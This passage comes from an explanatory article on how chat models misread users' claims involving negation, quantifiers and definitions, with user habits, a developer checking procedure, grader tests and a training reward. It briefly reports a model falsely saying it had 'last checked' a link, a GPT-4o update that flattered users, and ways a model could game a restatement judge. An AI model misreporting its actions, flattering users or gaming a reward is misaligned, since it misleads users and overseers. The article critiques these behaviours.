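| Give a range, or say whether exceptions matter | "Most buses here run late" | "Most buses here run late, though plenty are on time" |
| Define the key word and name the reading you don't mean | "Our street isn't safe" | "Our street isn't safe. I mean the traffic, not crime" |

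Yoon and colleagues found that current models often give the same answer when "not" is added to a question, which is one reason to prefer positive wording. In *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, Rezaei and Blanco (2024) tested a remedy on a small language model that answered questions about passages containing negation. They kept the negated sentence and added a paraphrase intended to avoid negation. This raised accuracy from 64.9 to 67.1 percent, while an ordinary paraphrase raised it to 65.7 percent. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) also suggests that "use X" is easier for coding models to follow than "do not use Y".

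Positive wording can also change the meaning. In a sample of 100 of the paraphrases that helped most, only 64 kept the original meaning. One turned a date "not used in modern times" into one used in ancient times. Users can make the same mistake when they reword their own claims. For example, someone who isn't against a new road may not be for it either. They can keep the negation and add a positive sentence, as in "I'm not against the new road. I'm undecided."

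The advice on placing "not" is based on reasoning. Only the first sentence about the pool could mean that it is still open. The form of a negation can matter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning but different wordings of the negation, such as "incorrect" and "not correct". Tone may explain part of this, because "Is it not correct that ...?" can sound like a request to agree.

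The case for ranges is also reasoning. A range, or a remark about exceptions, makes it clear how many counterexamples a rebuttal would need.

Supplying definitions has better support, since it greatly improved accuracy in most of Wu and Xiao's tests. Naming the unwanted reading is riskier. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 414 tasks in which a user suggests a change and then rejects it, for example by considering two bags but sticking with four. Even when the whole task was in one message, the average accuracy of eight models fell from 91.7 to 84.2 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 93 to 87 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 95 to 93 percent.

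*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a related problem in Qwen2.5 7B, a small model. When told not to use a particular word, the model still used it in 5 percent of cases where the word was an unlikely answer and 44 percent where it was a very likely one. Naming the word sometimes made it more probable. Users should therefore rely mainly on a positive definition, and can add "not crime" if the definition alone leaves that reading open.

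### Warning the model about negation

Instead of rewording a claim, a user could add a general instruction to be careful. Barreto and Jana tested four such prompts on about 90,000 sentences that models had to label true or false. One warning told the model to "pay attention to any negation" and to "distractors", meaning sentences that don't make sense. The other listed negation words such as "not" and "never". Two further prompts gave the model a persona, either a linguistic expert or an expert in analysing negations. These are the percentages of correct answers:

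| Model | No added prompt | Warning about negation and distractors | Warning listing negation words | Linguistic expert | Negation expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 Base | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 53.6 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.9 | 68.6 | 66.3 | 64.4 | 64.7 |
| IBM Granite 3.0 2B | 57.8 | 60.9 | 60.3 | 60.2 | 59.2 |

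The largest gain was 3.2 percentage points, for Granite. Three of the five models scored between 50 and 54 percent without any added prompt, and guessing would score about 50. Both personas lowered the score of the strongest model, Qwen2.5 14B.

Barreto and Jana also report that Granite's accuracy rose by 25 points, but only to 32 percent, on distractor sentences. These are false because one word has been swapped, as when "A study may be a document" becomes "A use may be a document". The linguistic expert persona cut FLAN-T5 Base's accuracy on such sentences from 90 to 50 percent.

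Swapping the warning and the question also changed some scores, lowering Qwen1.5 1.8B from 53.0 to 50.6 percent and raising Qwen1.5 7B from 60.4 to 62.6 percent. These changes are about as large as most of the gains from the prompts. FLAN-T5 and GPT-2 barely changed, but they were close to guessing in either order. All of these models are small and old, so the study gives users of current chat models little reason to add a warning or a persona. They can reword an ambiguous sentence instead, which at least removes the ambiguity.

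### Checking the restatement

| Habit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a quotation and a restatement | "What do you think?" | "Quote my claim, restate it in your own words, then say whether you agree" |
| Apply the situation test | "Is that roughly what I said?" | "Could my claim be true and this restatement false, or the reverse?" |
| Correct the exact word that changed | "That's not what I said" | "I wrote 'often'. Please answer that claim" |

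If a user asks the model to quote their claim before restating it, the exact words appear directly before the restatement, where both the user and the model can compare them. This argument rests on reasoning, but a related experiment supports it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had GPT-5.5 write database queries in simulated conversations where the user's request changed. When the user switched tasks, restating all the current requirements at every turn raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent. The model scored 80 percent when the whole task came in one message.

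Those restatements were always correct because the researchers supplied them. A model's own restatement may be wrong, so asking for one helps only if the user reads it. If a lot depends on the answer, the user can ask the model to stop after the restatement and wait for confirmation.

Users should apply the situation test themselves, because models can be poor at finding their own misreadings. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a traveller who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." The assistant takes this to mean before 6 p.m., so every flight it then suggests is wrong. The traveller can reject each flight without learning which earlier answer the assistant misread, but a restatement would have revealed the mistake immediately.

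In one experiment by Morosini and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B played a guessing game and, after a wrong guess, ranked its earlier interpretations by how likely each was to have misled it. The model recovered in 41 percent fewer further exchanges on average when a separate statistical method did the ranking. The researchers suggest that whatever caused the misreading may also have affected the model's diagnosis.

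### Correcting a misreading

The reply "That's not what I said" doesn't identify which word the model got wrong. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) compared vague and specific challenges to models' answers to maths questions. Mistral 7B kept 64 percent of its correct answers after a plain "Are you sure?" and 92 percent when the challenge named the answer in doubt.

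GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept about 98 percent or more of their correct answers to solvable questions, however the researchers worded the challenge. But they corrected fewer than a quarter of their wrong answers, and none of the challenges supplied the right one. A user who is correcting a restatement knows which word they wrote and can supply it.

Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied how people challenge chatbots in practice. He searched a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, found 24 in which a user kept challenging an error, and analysed six of them closely. The errors were factual, not misreadings of an opinion. Users responded in four ways:

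- They contradicted the model, usually with the correct information, as in "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" about an asteroid's number.
- They tested the model with a question whose answer they already knew.
- They proposed an explanation for the error, as in "did you hallucinate?"
- They complained.

Even after a model accepts a correction, the rest of its new restatement needs checking. When the user supplied the asteroid's number, the model corrected its mistake in the next reply. Another user asked about a Canadian court case and had to explain that it concerned the right to withdraw medical care. The model agreed but then invented a husband who wanted a feeding tube removed, and the user had to object twice more.

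Complaining or asking for an explanation was less useful. When one user complained about a series of bad web links, the model apologised and suggested that the link had changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked. Erdal argues that such replies mirror the user's demand for an explanation. He found most of the conversations by searching for repeated apologies, which favours cases where the problem continued, so the study can't show how often corrections succeed.

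### The same chat or a new one

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) advises users to start a new chat and restate everything there. In its tests, GPT-4o averaged 93 percent when full instructions came in one message and 59 percent when they arrived in pieces. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised the average to 77 percent.

Newer models handle simple corrections better. Tack and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's accuracy in maths fell only from 99 to 97 percent when a user revised two details during a conversation, but fell to 80.5 percent when the user also added details and switched tasks. Long disputes may do more harm. When Chen and colleagues had a user propose and reject four changes in a row, accuracy fell by an average of 21 percentage points across four models, compared with 8 points after four rounds of harmless clarification.

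The model's own earlier replies contribute to the problem in some conversations. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and replaced the earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But among 237 conversations that had gone badly, 64 percent contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result.

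*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) uses questions about videos to compare hiding a model's earlier replies with telling the model that its answer was wrong. For LLaVA-Video 7B, hiding the replies raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, and telling it that it was wrong raised accuracy by 1. The two methods led to similar accuracy for GPT-4.1 and two other models.

Starting again can also throw away useful information. In the guessing game, Morosini and colleagues found that restarting with only the knowledge that the last guess was wrong took 42 further exchanges on average, while checking earlier interpretations with the user in random order took 22. In conversations about tasks such as hotel bookings, restarting was slightly quicker than checking. The user with the court case had already restarted once, with essentially the same request, and got a different false story.

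A reasonable first step is to correct the misread word once in the same chat. If the misreading comes back, the user can edit the original message, where the product allows this, or start a new chat with the reworded claim and any useful context from the old one.

### The intelligence example rewritten

The user originally wrote: "I'm not saying intelligence doesn't matter for success. I'm saying most jobs don't reward it, and some punish it." With these habits, the message might become:

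"Intelligence matters for success, but most jobs don't reward it with pay or promotion, and some punish it. By 'intelligence' I mean good judgement, not IQ scores. Plenty of jobs do reward it. Quote my claim and restate it before you say whether you agree."

| Change | Error it should help prevent |
|---|---|
| "Intelligence matters for success" | The model attributes to the user the view that intelligence doesn't matter |
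| "with pay or promotion" | The model replaces rewards with job performance |
| "good judgement, not IQ scores" | The model replaces intelligence with IQ |
| "Plenty of jobs do reward it" | The model treats a few exceptions as a refutation |
| "Quote my claim and restate it" | The model rebuts a changed claim before the user notices the change |

The new opening is a stronger claim than the old one, which neither denied nor asserted that intelligence matters. It is fair if the user believes it. An undecided user could write "I'm leaving open whether intelligence matters for success." The "don't" in "don't reward it" should stay, because "most jobs ignore it" would leave out the jobs that punish intelligence.

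### Costs

The rewritten message has 45 words instead of 19 and sounds less natural. Rewriting a message this way is too much trouble for a passing remark, but may be worthwhile if the user plans to rely on the answer.

Replacing a vague quantifier with a numerical range helps only if the user has a range in mind. The rewrite keeps "most" because the user hasn't counted any jobs. If they wrote "70 to 80 percent of jobs", the model could reasonably ask for a source, or refute the claim with a survey that found 65 percent.

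Users can tell the model, "If you disagree, quote the words you disagree with." The model can still object, but if it is arguing against something the user never wrote, it will have trouble finding words to quote. Telling it never to disagree would stop useful corrections along with misplaced rebuttals, because the model can't distinguish the two when it has misread a claim.

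## What developers can do

A user has to ask the model to quote their claim before answering, but a developer can have the software check every restatement. The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have tested some of its steps on other tasks, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on opinions.

### A procedure for checking restatements

Suppose a user writes: "Most of the shops on our high street aren't struggling. By 'struggling' I mean behind on the rent." The model drafts this reply: "You say the high street is thriving, but it gets a fifth fewer visitors than in 2019." A program could check the draft in four steps.

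1. Keep the user's exact words. The program stores the message, along with any earlier message that defines one of its terms, and supplies both word for word at every later step. Storage is cheap, though the model has to process the extra text each time. The step fails if the program keeps the wrong messages. The definition of "struggling" might be twenty messages back, and a summary may have replaced it.

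2. Extract the claim. A model fills in a short record of the subject ("the shops on our high street"), the quantifier ("most"), the negation (the "n't", which applies to "struggling") and the defined term. It also notes whether the user asserts the claim, denies it or only mentions it. This record is itself a restatement, so it can go wrong in the same ways. Copying words from the message helps, because ordinary software can then confirm that no "not" or "most" has gone missing. But a word list may overlook negations like "hardly" and "deny", and it can't determine what a negation applies to. This step takes one short call to a model.

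3. Compare the draft with the claim in both directions. The model applies the situation test. Most of the shops might be paying their rent but barely breaking even, which fits the user's claim but not "thriving". Or two department stores might be doing so well that the street thrives, although most of the small shops owe rent. The restatement therefore fails both ways. This step can go wrong because a model that misread the claim while drafting may misread it again while checking. This step takes two calls, which can run at the same time.

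4. Repair the restatement, quote the user or ask a question. Here the user has explained the key word, so the model can write "You say most of the shops aren't behind on the rent." A repair can introduce a new error, so it needs a fresh comparison, and if it fails, the model should quote the user. A question makes sense when the message has two plausible readings that call for different replies. Even a quotation can mislead if the model cuts it short and loses "most of".

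After correcting its restatement of a user's claim, the model also has to check whether its objection still applies. Suppose it misread a claim that shops are paying their rent as "the high street is thriving". A fall in visitors counts against the misreading, but shops can lose visitors and still pay the rent. The model should either present the visitor figure as background or look for evidence about rent arrears.

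An unchecked reply takes one call to the model. With this procedure it takes four, for the draft, the extraction and the two comparisons. If a share *p* of drafts needs one repair and two new comparisons, the average is

calls = 4 + 3*p*

which comes to 4.6 if one draft in five needs repair. The extra calls are short, so computation should rise by much less than this suggests, unless the checking model reasons at length. The extraction can run while the model is drafting, so the user waits for 2 + 2*p* rounds, or 2.4 in this example, instead of one.

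A program that checks the restatement before the model writes the rest of its reply would shorten the wait and keep the model from rebutting a claim the user didn't make. This works only if the model writes the restatement out. Otherwise the program has to wait for the whole reply and infer which claim its objections would refute.

### How well models check for small changes

The comparison step relies on a model to detect small changes in meaning. In November 2026, Kaliutau tested four models on this task and found that they missed far more changes when the surrounding text was also new.

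The test used 80 model-written passages of 47 to 262 words, each with one planted change. Forty of the changes altered how possible or necessary something was, 29 altered a frequency or quantity (as in "some streams" to "all streams"), and 11 altered precision. The models had to judge whether the new version kept the original meaning, under three conditions:

- The new version contained the planted change and was otherwise identical to the original.
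- Gemma 4 31B had reworded everything except the sentence with the planted change.
- The judge saw the same reworded passage, with a short checklist that told it to look for changes in negation, certainty, frequency, scope and cause.

The table shows how many altered passages each judge approved when it should have rejected them all. The differences are in percentage points and include only passages with usable verdicts in both conditions.

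| Judge | Change alone | Reworded | Reworded, with checklist | Rise from rewording | Fall from checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

One planted change replaced "often" with "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this change when it appeared alone. It approved the reworded passage containing the change, although its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". When given the checklist, it rejected the same passage, citing that shift and one other.

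In this case DeepSeek found the change but didn't treat it as important. A developer could have the judge only list the differences and use a fixed rule to reject any change of quantifier. Most wrong approvals may have a different cause, though, since only 26 of the judges' 166 explanations for approving reworded passages contained both the original word and its replacement.

A review of 24 reworded passages found that rewording may have changed the meaning of 20 in other ways. This makes the rise in approvals more striking, because the judges had extra reasons to reject those passages. But it also makes the checklist's effect harder to interpret, since judges may have rejected passages because of these other changes.

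Of the 960 planned verdicts, 36 were missing or unusable. This is partly why only three of the eight comparisons met the standards Kaliutau had set in advance. The missing verdicts could not have changed the direction of any of the eight.

A bigger problem for developers is that the test had no faithful paraphrases. The harmless version of each passage only added a heading to the original, so a judge that rejected every reworded passage would have looked perfect. GLM showed a slight sign of being too strict, accepting 74 of 78 passages with added headings without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it. The other three judges accepted them all.

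False alarms could outnumber real errors. If a model misstated 100 claims out of 1,000, and a checker caught 90 of those errors but also flagged 180 of the 900 faithful restatements, two thirds of its 270 alarms would be false. If the model asked the user a question after every alarm, 180 of those questions would be unnecessary. If it quoted the user instead, a false alarm would only make the sentence clumsier. Quoting is therefore the safer response to an alarm until someone measures the false alarm rate.

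The results also suggest showing the checker as little text as possible. A restatement in a chat reply is often a single clause, so the program can compare that clause with the user's claim and leave out the fluent paragraph around it. When the planted change was the only difference, GLM and Qwen together wrongly approved only one passage. Gemma wrongly approved 34, so the choice of checker also matters. The checklist adds only a few lines to the prompt.

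### When the model should ask

A clarifying question costs the user an exchange every time. An openly stated guess costs an exchange only when it is wrong and the user has to correct it. If *q* is the probability that the guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question, asking is better when

*qL* > *c*

In a casual argument, a wrong guess about what the user meant is about as bad as interrupting them with a question, so the model should usually guess and state its guess. A wrong guess is much worse if the user is unlikely to notice it or will act on the answer, so even a small doubt can then justify a question.

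OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, similarly recommends weighing the trouble of asking a question against the risk of a wrong assumption. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another Rochester. If a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask for details first, because a generic card wouldn't be much use. Instead of asking a trivial question, the model may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct.

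Microsoft's *Design interaction behavior*, a guide for people who build assistants, has a simpler rule. When a request is ambiguous, the assistant should "name the ambiguity and ask one clarifying question." This makes an assistant predictable, but nearly every opinion is somewhat ambiguous, so the assistant would ask too many questions about opinions unless the developer limited the rule to ambiguities that affect the reply.

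A model also has to recognise when a question leaves out information needed to answer it. Huang's master's thesis, *Who won the last elections?* (2025), studied such questions. For example, the answer to "When did we become a unified country?" depends on who "we" are, but Llama 3.3 70B interpreted "we" as the United States. Huang found that models recognised incomplete questions significantly more accurately when the prompt included a classification of the ways a question can be incomplete.

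Huang then ran the best detector on large collections of test questions. Incomplete questions were common, and leading commercial models scored worse on them. The answer keys may partly explain the lower scores, because a key that allows for only one reading marks other reasonable answers as wrong. Training on such a key would teach a model to guess the expected reading, and would never reward it for asking a clarifying question.

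Huang's work concerns factual questions. A model that detects a gap in a user's claim must still decide whether to ask about it. "Most jobs don't reward intelligence", for example, doesn't specify the country, the decade or the kind of job. The model needs to ask about one of these only if the answer would change its reply. Covering every possible reading isn't a good alternative, since Huang cites research suggesting that long, hedged answers make users less satisfied.

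Frequent questions may also make users less careful. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions checked the replies less. The program should therefore store the user's answer alongside the original claim and check the next draft against both.

A good clarifying question gives the possible meanings of an ambiguous term, as in "By 'intelligence', do you mean IQ scores or good judgement?" The user can answer in two words. "Could you clarify?" leaves the user to work out which word was unclear.

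### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies want their models to consider more than the literal wording of a message. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction, and mentions that a user "might forget a 'not'". When the model suspects such a slip, it should lean towards asking the user before it takes an action with serious consequences.

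That advice makes sense for an instruction like "Delete the files I need", but with opinions it could encourage the error seen in the negation experiments. A user who writes "I don't regret failing that exam" may mean exactly that, but a model could treat the "don't" as a mistake because the sentence is unlikely. The model also has less reason to ask, since no harmful action is involved. It could at least state its reading, for example "I'm taking it that you're glad you failed, or at least not sorry."

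Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives two examples of the rule, quoted earlier, that requests should be read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Restating a claim is similar to editing the essay, because in both cases the model should change the wording without changing what the writer claims.

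The same rule can apply to an opinion. If a user writes "Everyone hates the new logo", pointing to one person who likes it would be too literal, while treating the sentence as a claim about the company's brand approval scores would be too loose.

OpenAI also gives examples of how to disagree. When a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," the model should argue for taxes, because the user has invited it to. When a user asks "So you know how the Earth is flat?", the model should briefly mention the scientific consensus and ask why the user wants to know. If the user insists, the model should keep its position without pressing the user to agree. OpenAI also wants models to clear up misunderstandings of what the user intends, which would cover misread claims as well as requests.

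OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an 18 August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". Correcting a premise is useful only if the user holds it, so a model trained to correct premises more often must also identify the user's premises accurately.

These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as part of a public framework for how models "should behave", and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that "significant gaps remain" between such specifications and what models do. It cites the GPT-4o update that flattered users, which went against OpenAI's Spec.

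### Training on small differences

A developer can teach a model to pay attention to words like "not" and "most" by training it on pairs of sentences that differ only in such a word and need different answers. CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negation, has a useful design for this. As *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) explains, each question comes with an original passage and three edited versions. This constructed example has the same structure:

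| Version | Text | "Does a six-year-old have to pay?" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "No child has to pay" | No |
| Paraphrase | "Children get in free" | No |
| Different scope | "Not every child has to pay" | It depends |
| Negation removed | "Every child has to pay" | Yes |

The paraphrase matters as much as the other two edits. A model trained only on sentences whose meaning had changed could learn to treat any rewording as an error, and would then raise many false alarms when used as a checker.

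*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) lists other ways researchers have tried to train models on negation, including unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of wrong continuations, and contrastive learning, which teaches a model to represent different meanings differently. It also cites a study in which models still struggled with negation after fine-tuning on relevant data, and later work in which training models to follow instructions helped.

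After fine-tuning, a model can score very well on a test without having learned a general skill. Models scored nearly perfectly on two tests of reasoning about negation after training on similar examples. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* therefore trained models on a general collection of sentence pairs instead.

*KOBEST* (2022), a set of Korean language tests, shows how a high score can mislead. The researchers fine-tuned models to judge whether sentences were positive or negative, then tested the models on training sentences they had reversed by adding a negation or swapping a word for its opposite. Every model did much worse on the reversed sentences, which suggests that the models had partly learned to match familiar phrases to labels.

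Training may not carry over to every kind of negation either. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) tested a version of RoBERTa, an early language model, after fine-tuning on sentence pairs with negation. The tests focused on negation that affects only part of a clause, as in "Not surprisingly, they lost", where they did lose. The model scored 0.59 out of 1 on pairs whose first sentence contained this kind of negation. The fine-tuning wasn't enough, though the score doesn't show whether it helped.

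Jung and colleagues found in 2026 that fine-tuning models on their Korean negation test improved the models' understanding of negation and their wider reading comprehension. This is the most encouraging result, and a better guide to what training can do now than results from older models such as RoBERTa and the *KOBEST* models. The study only tested reading, so a developer would have to test separately whether models trained this way restate opinions more faithfully.

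A developer could also reward faithful restatements directly. Let *o* be the user's original claim and *r* the restatement, and let a judge model estimate how likely each would be if the other were true. One possible reward is

reward = min(*P*(*r* | *o*), *P*(*o* | *r*))

Taking the minimum of the two probabilities gives a strengthened claim a low score. If a model changes "the bus is often late" to "the bus is always late", *P*(*o* | *r*) is 1, because a bus that is always late is also often late. But a bus that is often late usually isn't always late, so *P*(*r* | *o*) might be 0.1. The average would be 0.55, while the minimum is 0.1.

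This reward has several loopholes. A model could learn whatever wording the judge approves, accurate or not, and DeepSeek's 60 wrong approvals out of 77 show how many errors a judge might miss. It could also quote the user perfectly and then rebut something else, or stop restating claims openly while still misreading them. The developer would therefore need a separate reward for objections that address the user's actual claim. Agreement shouldn't earn a higher reward than disagreement when both represent the claim accurately, or the training would encourage flattery.

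### A test that scores the restatement separately

A test of the whole sequence has to distinguish a model that misreads claims from one that reads them correctly but objects too much. It also has to include claims that deserve an objection, or a model could get full marks by always agreeing.

Supplying the facts in the prompt would prevent gaps in the model's knowledge from affecting the results. For example, the model could receive a record of 100 bus journeys. All 100 buses were at least one minute late, and 60 were more than five minutes late, which is the bus company's definition of "late". The test then presents claims that differ in small ways:

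| What the user writes | Right response |
|---|---|
| "By the company's definition, the bus is often late" | Agree |
| "By the company's definition, the bus is always late" | Object |
| "I'm not saying the bus is always late by the company's definition" | Don't object |
| "The bus is always late. By 'late' I mean a minute or more" | Agree |

The last claim is true only under the user's own definition. A model that goes back to the company's definition would object and cite the 40 buses that were late by five minutes or less.

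One grader would compare the restatement with the user's claim in both directions, without seeing the rebuttal. Another would see the claim and the objection, with the restatement removed, and decide whether the objection counts against the claim. Their verdicts can combine in four ways:

| | Objection counts against the user's claim | Objection doesn't count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful restatement | Fair disagreement | Irrelevant objection |
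| Unfaithful restatement | Good objection, but the user is misquoted | Straw man |

A single overall grade would hide what kind of mistake the model made. An irrelevant objection after a faithful restatement suggests that the model objects too readily, while a straw man suggests that it misread the claim or reworded it badly. If the reply doesn't explicitly restate the claim, the grader should record that separately and not count it as a pass.

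The test also needs a score for objecting at the right times. Let *a* be the share of false claims that the model objects to, and *b* the share of true claims that it objects to. The score is

*a* − *b*

A model that always objects scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always agrees scores 0 − 0 = 0. Only a model that objects to every false claim and to no true claim scores 1.

Developers should keep some subjects and some kinds of negation out of the training data and use them for testing, so that a model can't score well just because it has seen similar examples.

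Developers should also test the graders, especially graders that are models. Before scoring any replies, the graders should grade restatements that people have already sorted into faithful and unfaithful, with plenty of full paraphrases among the faithful ones. This would measure the false alarm rate that Kaliutau's experiment left unknown.
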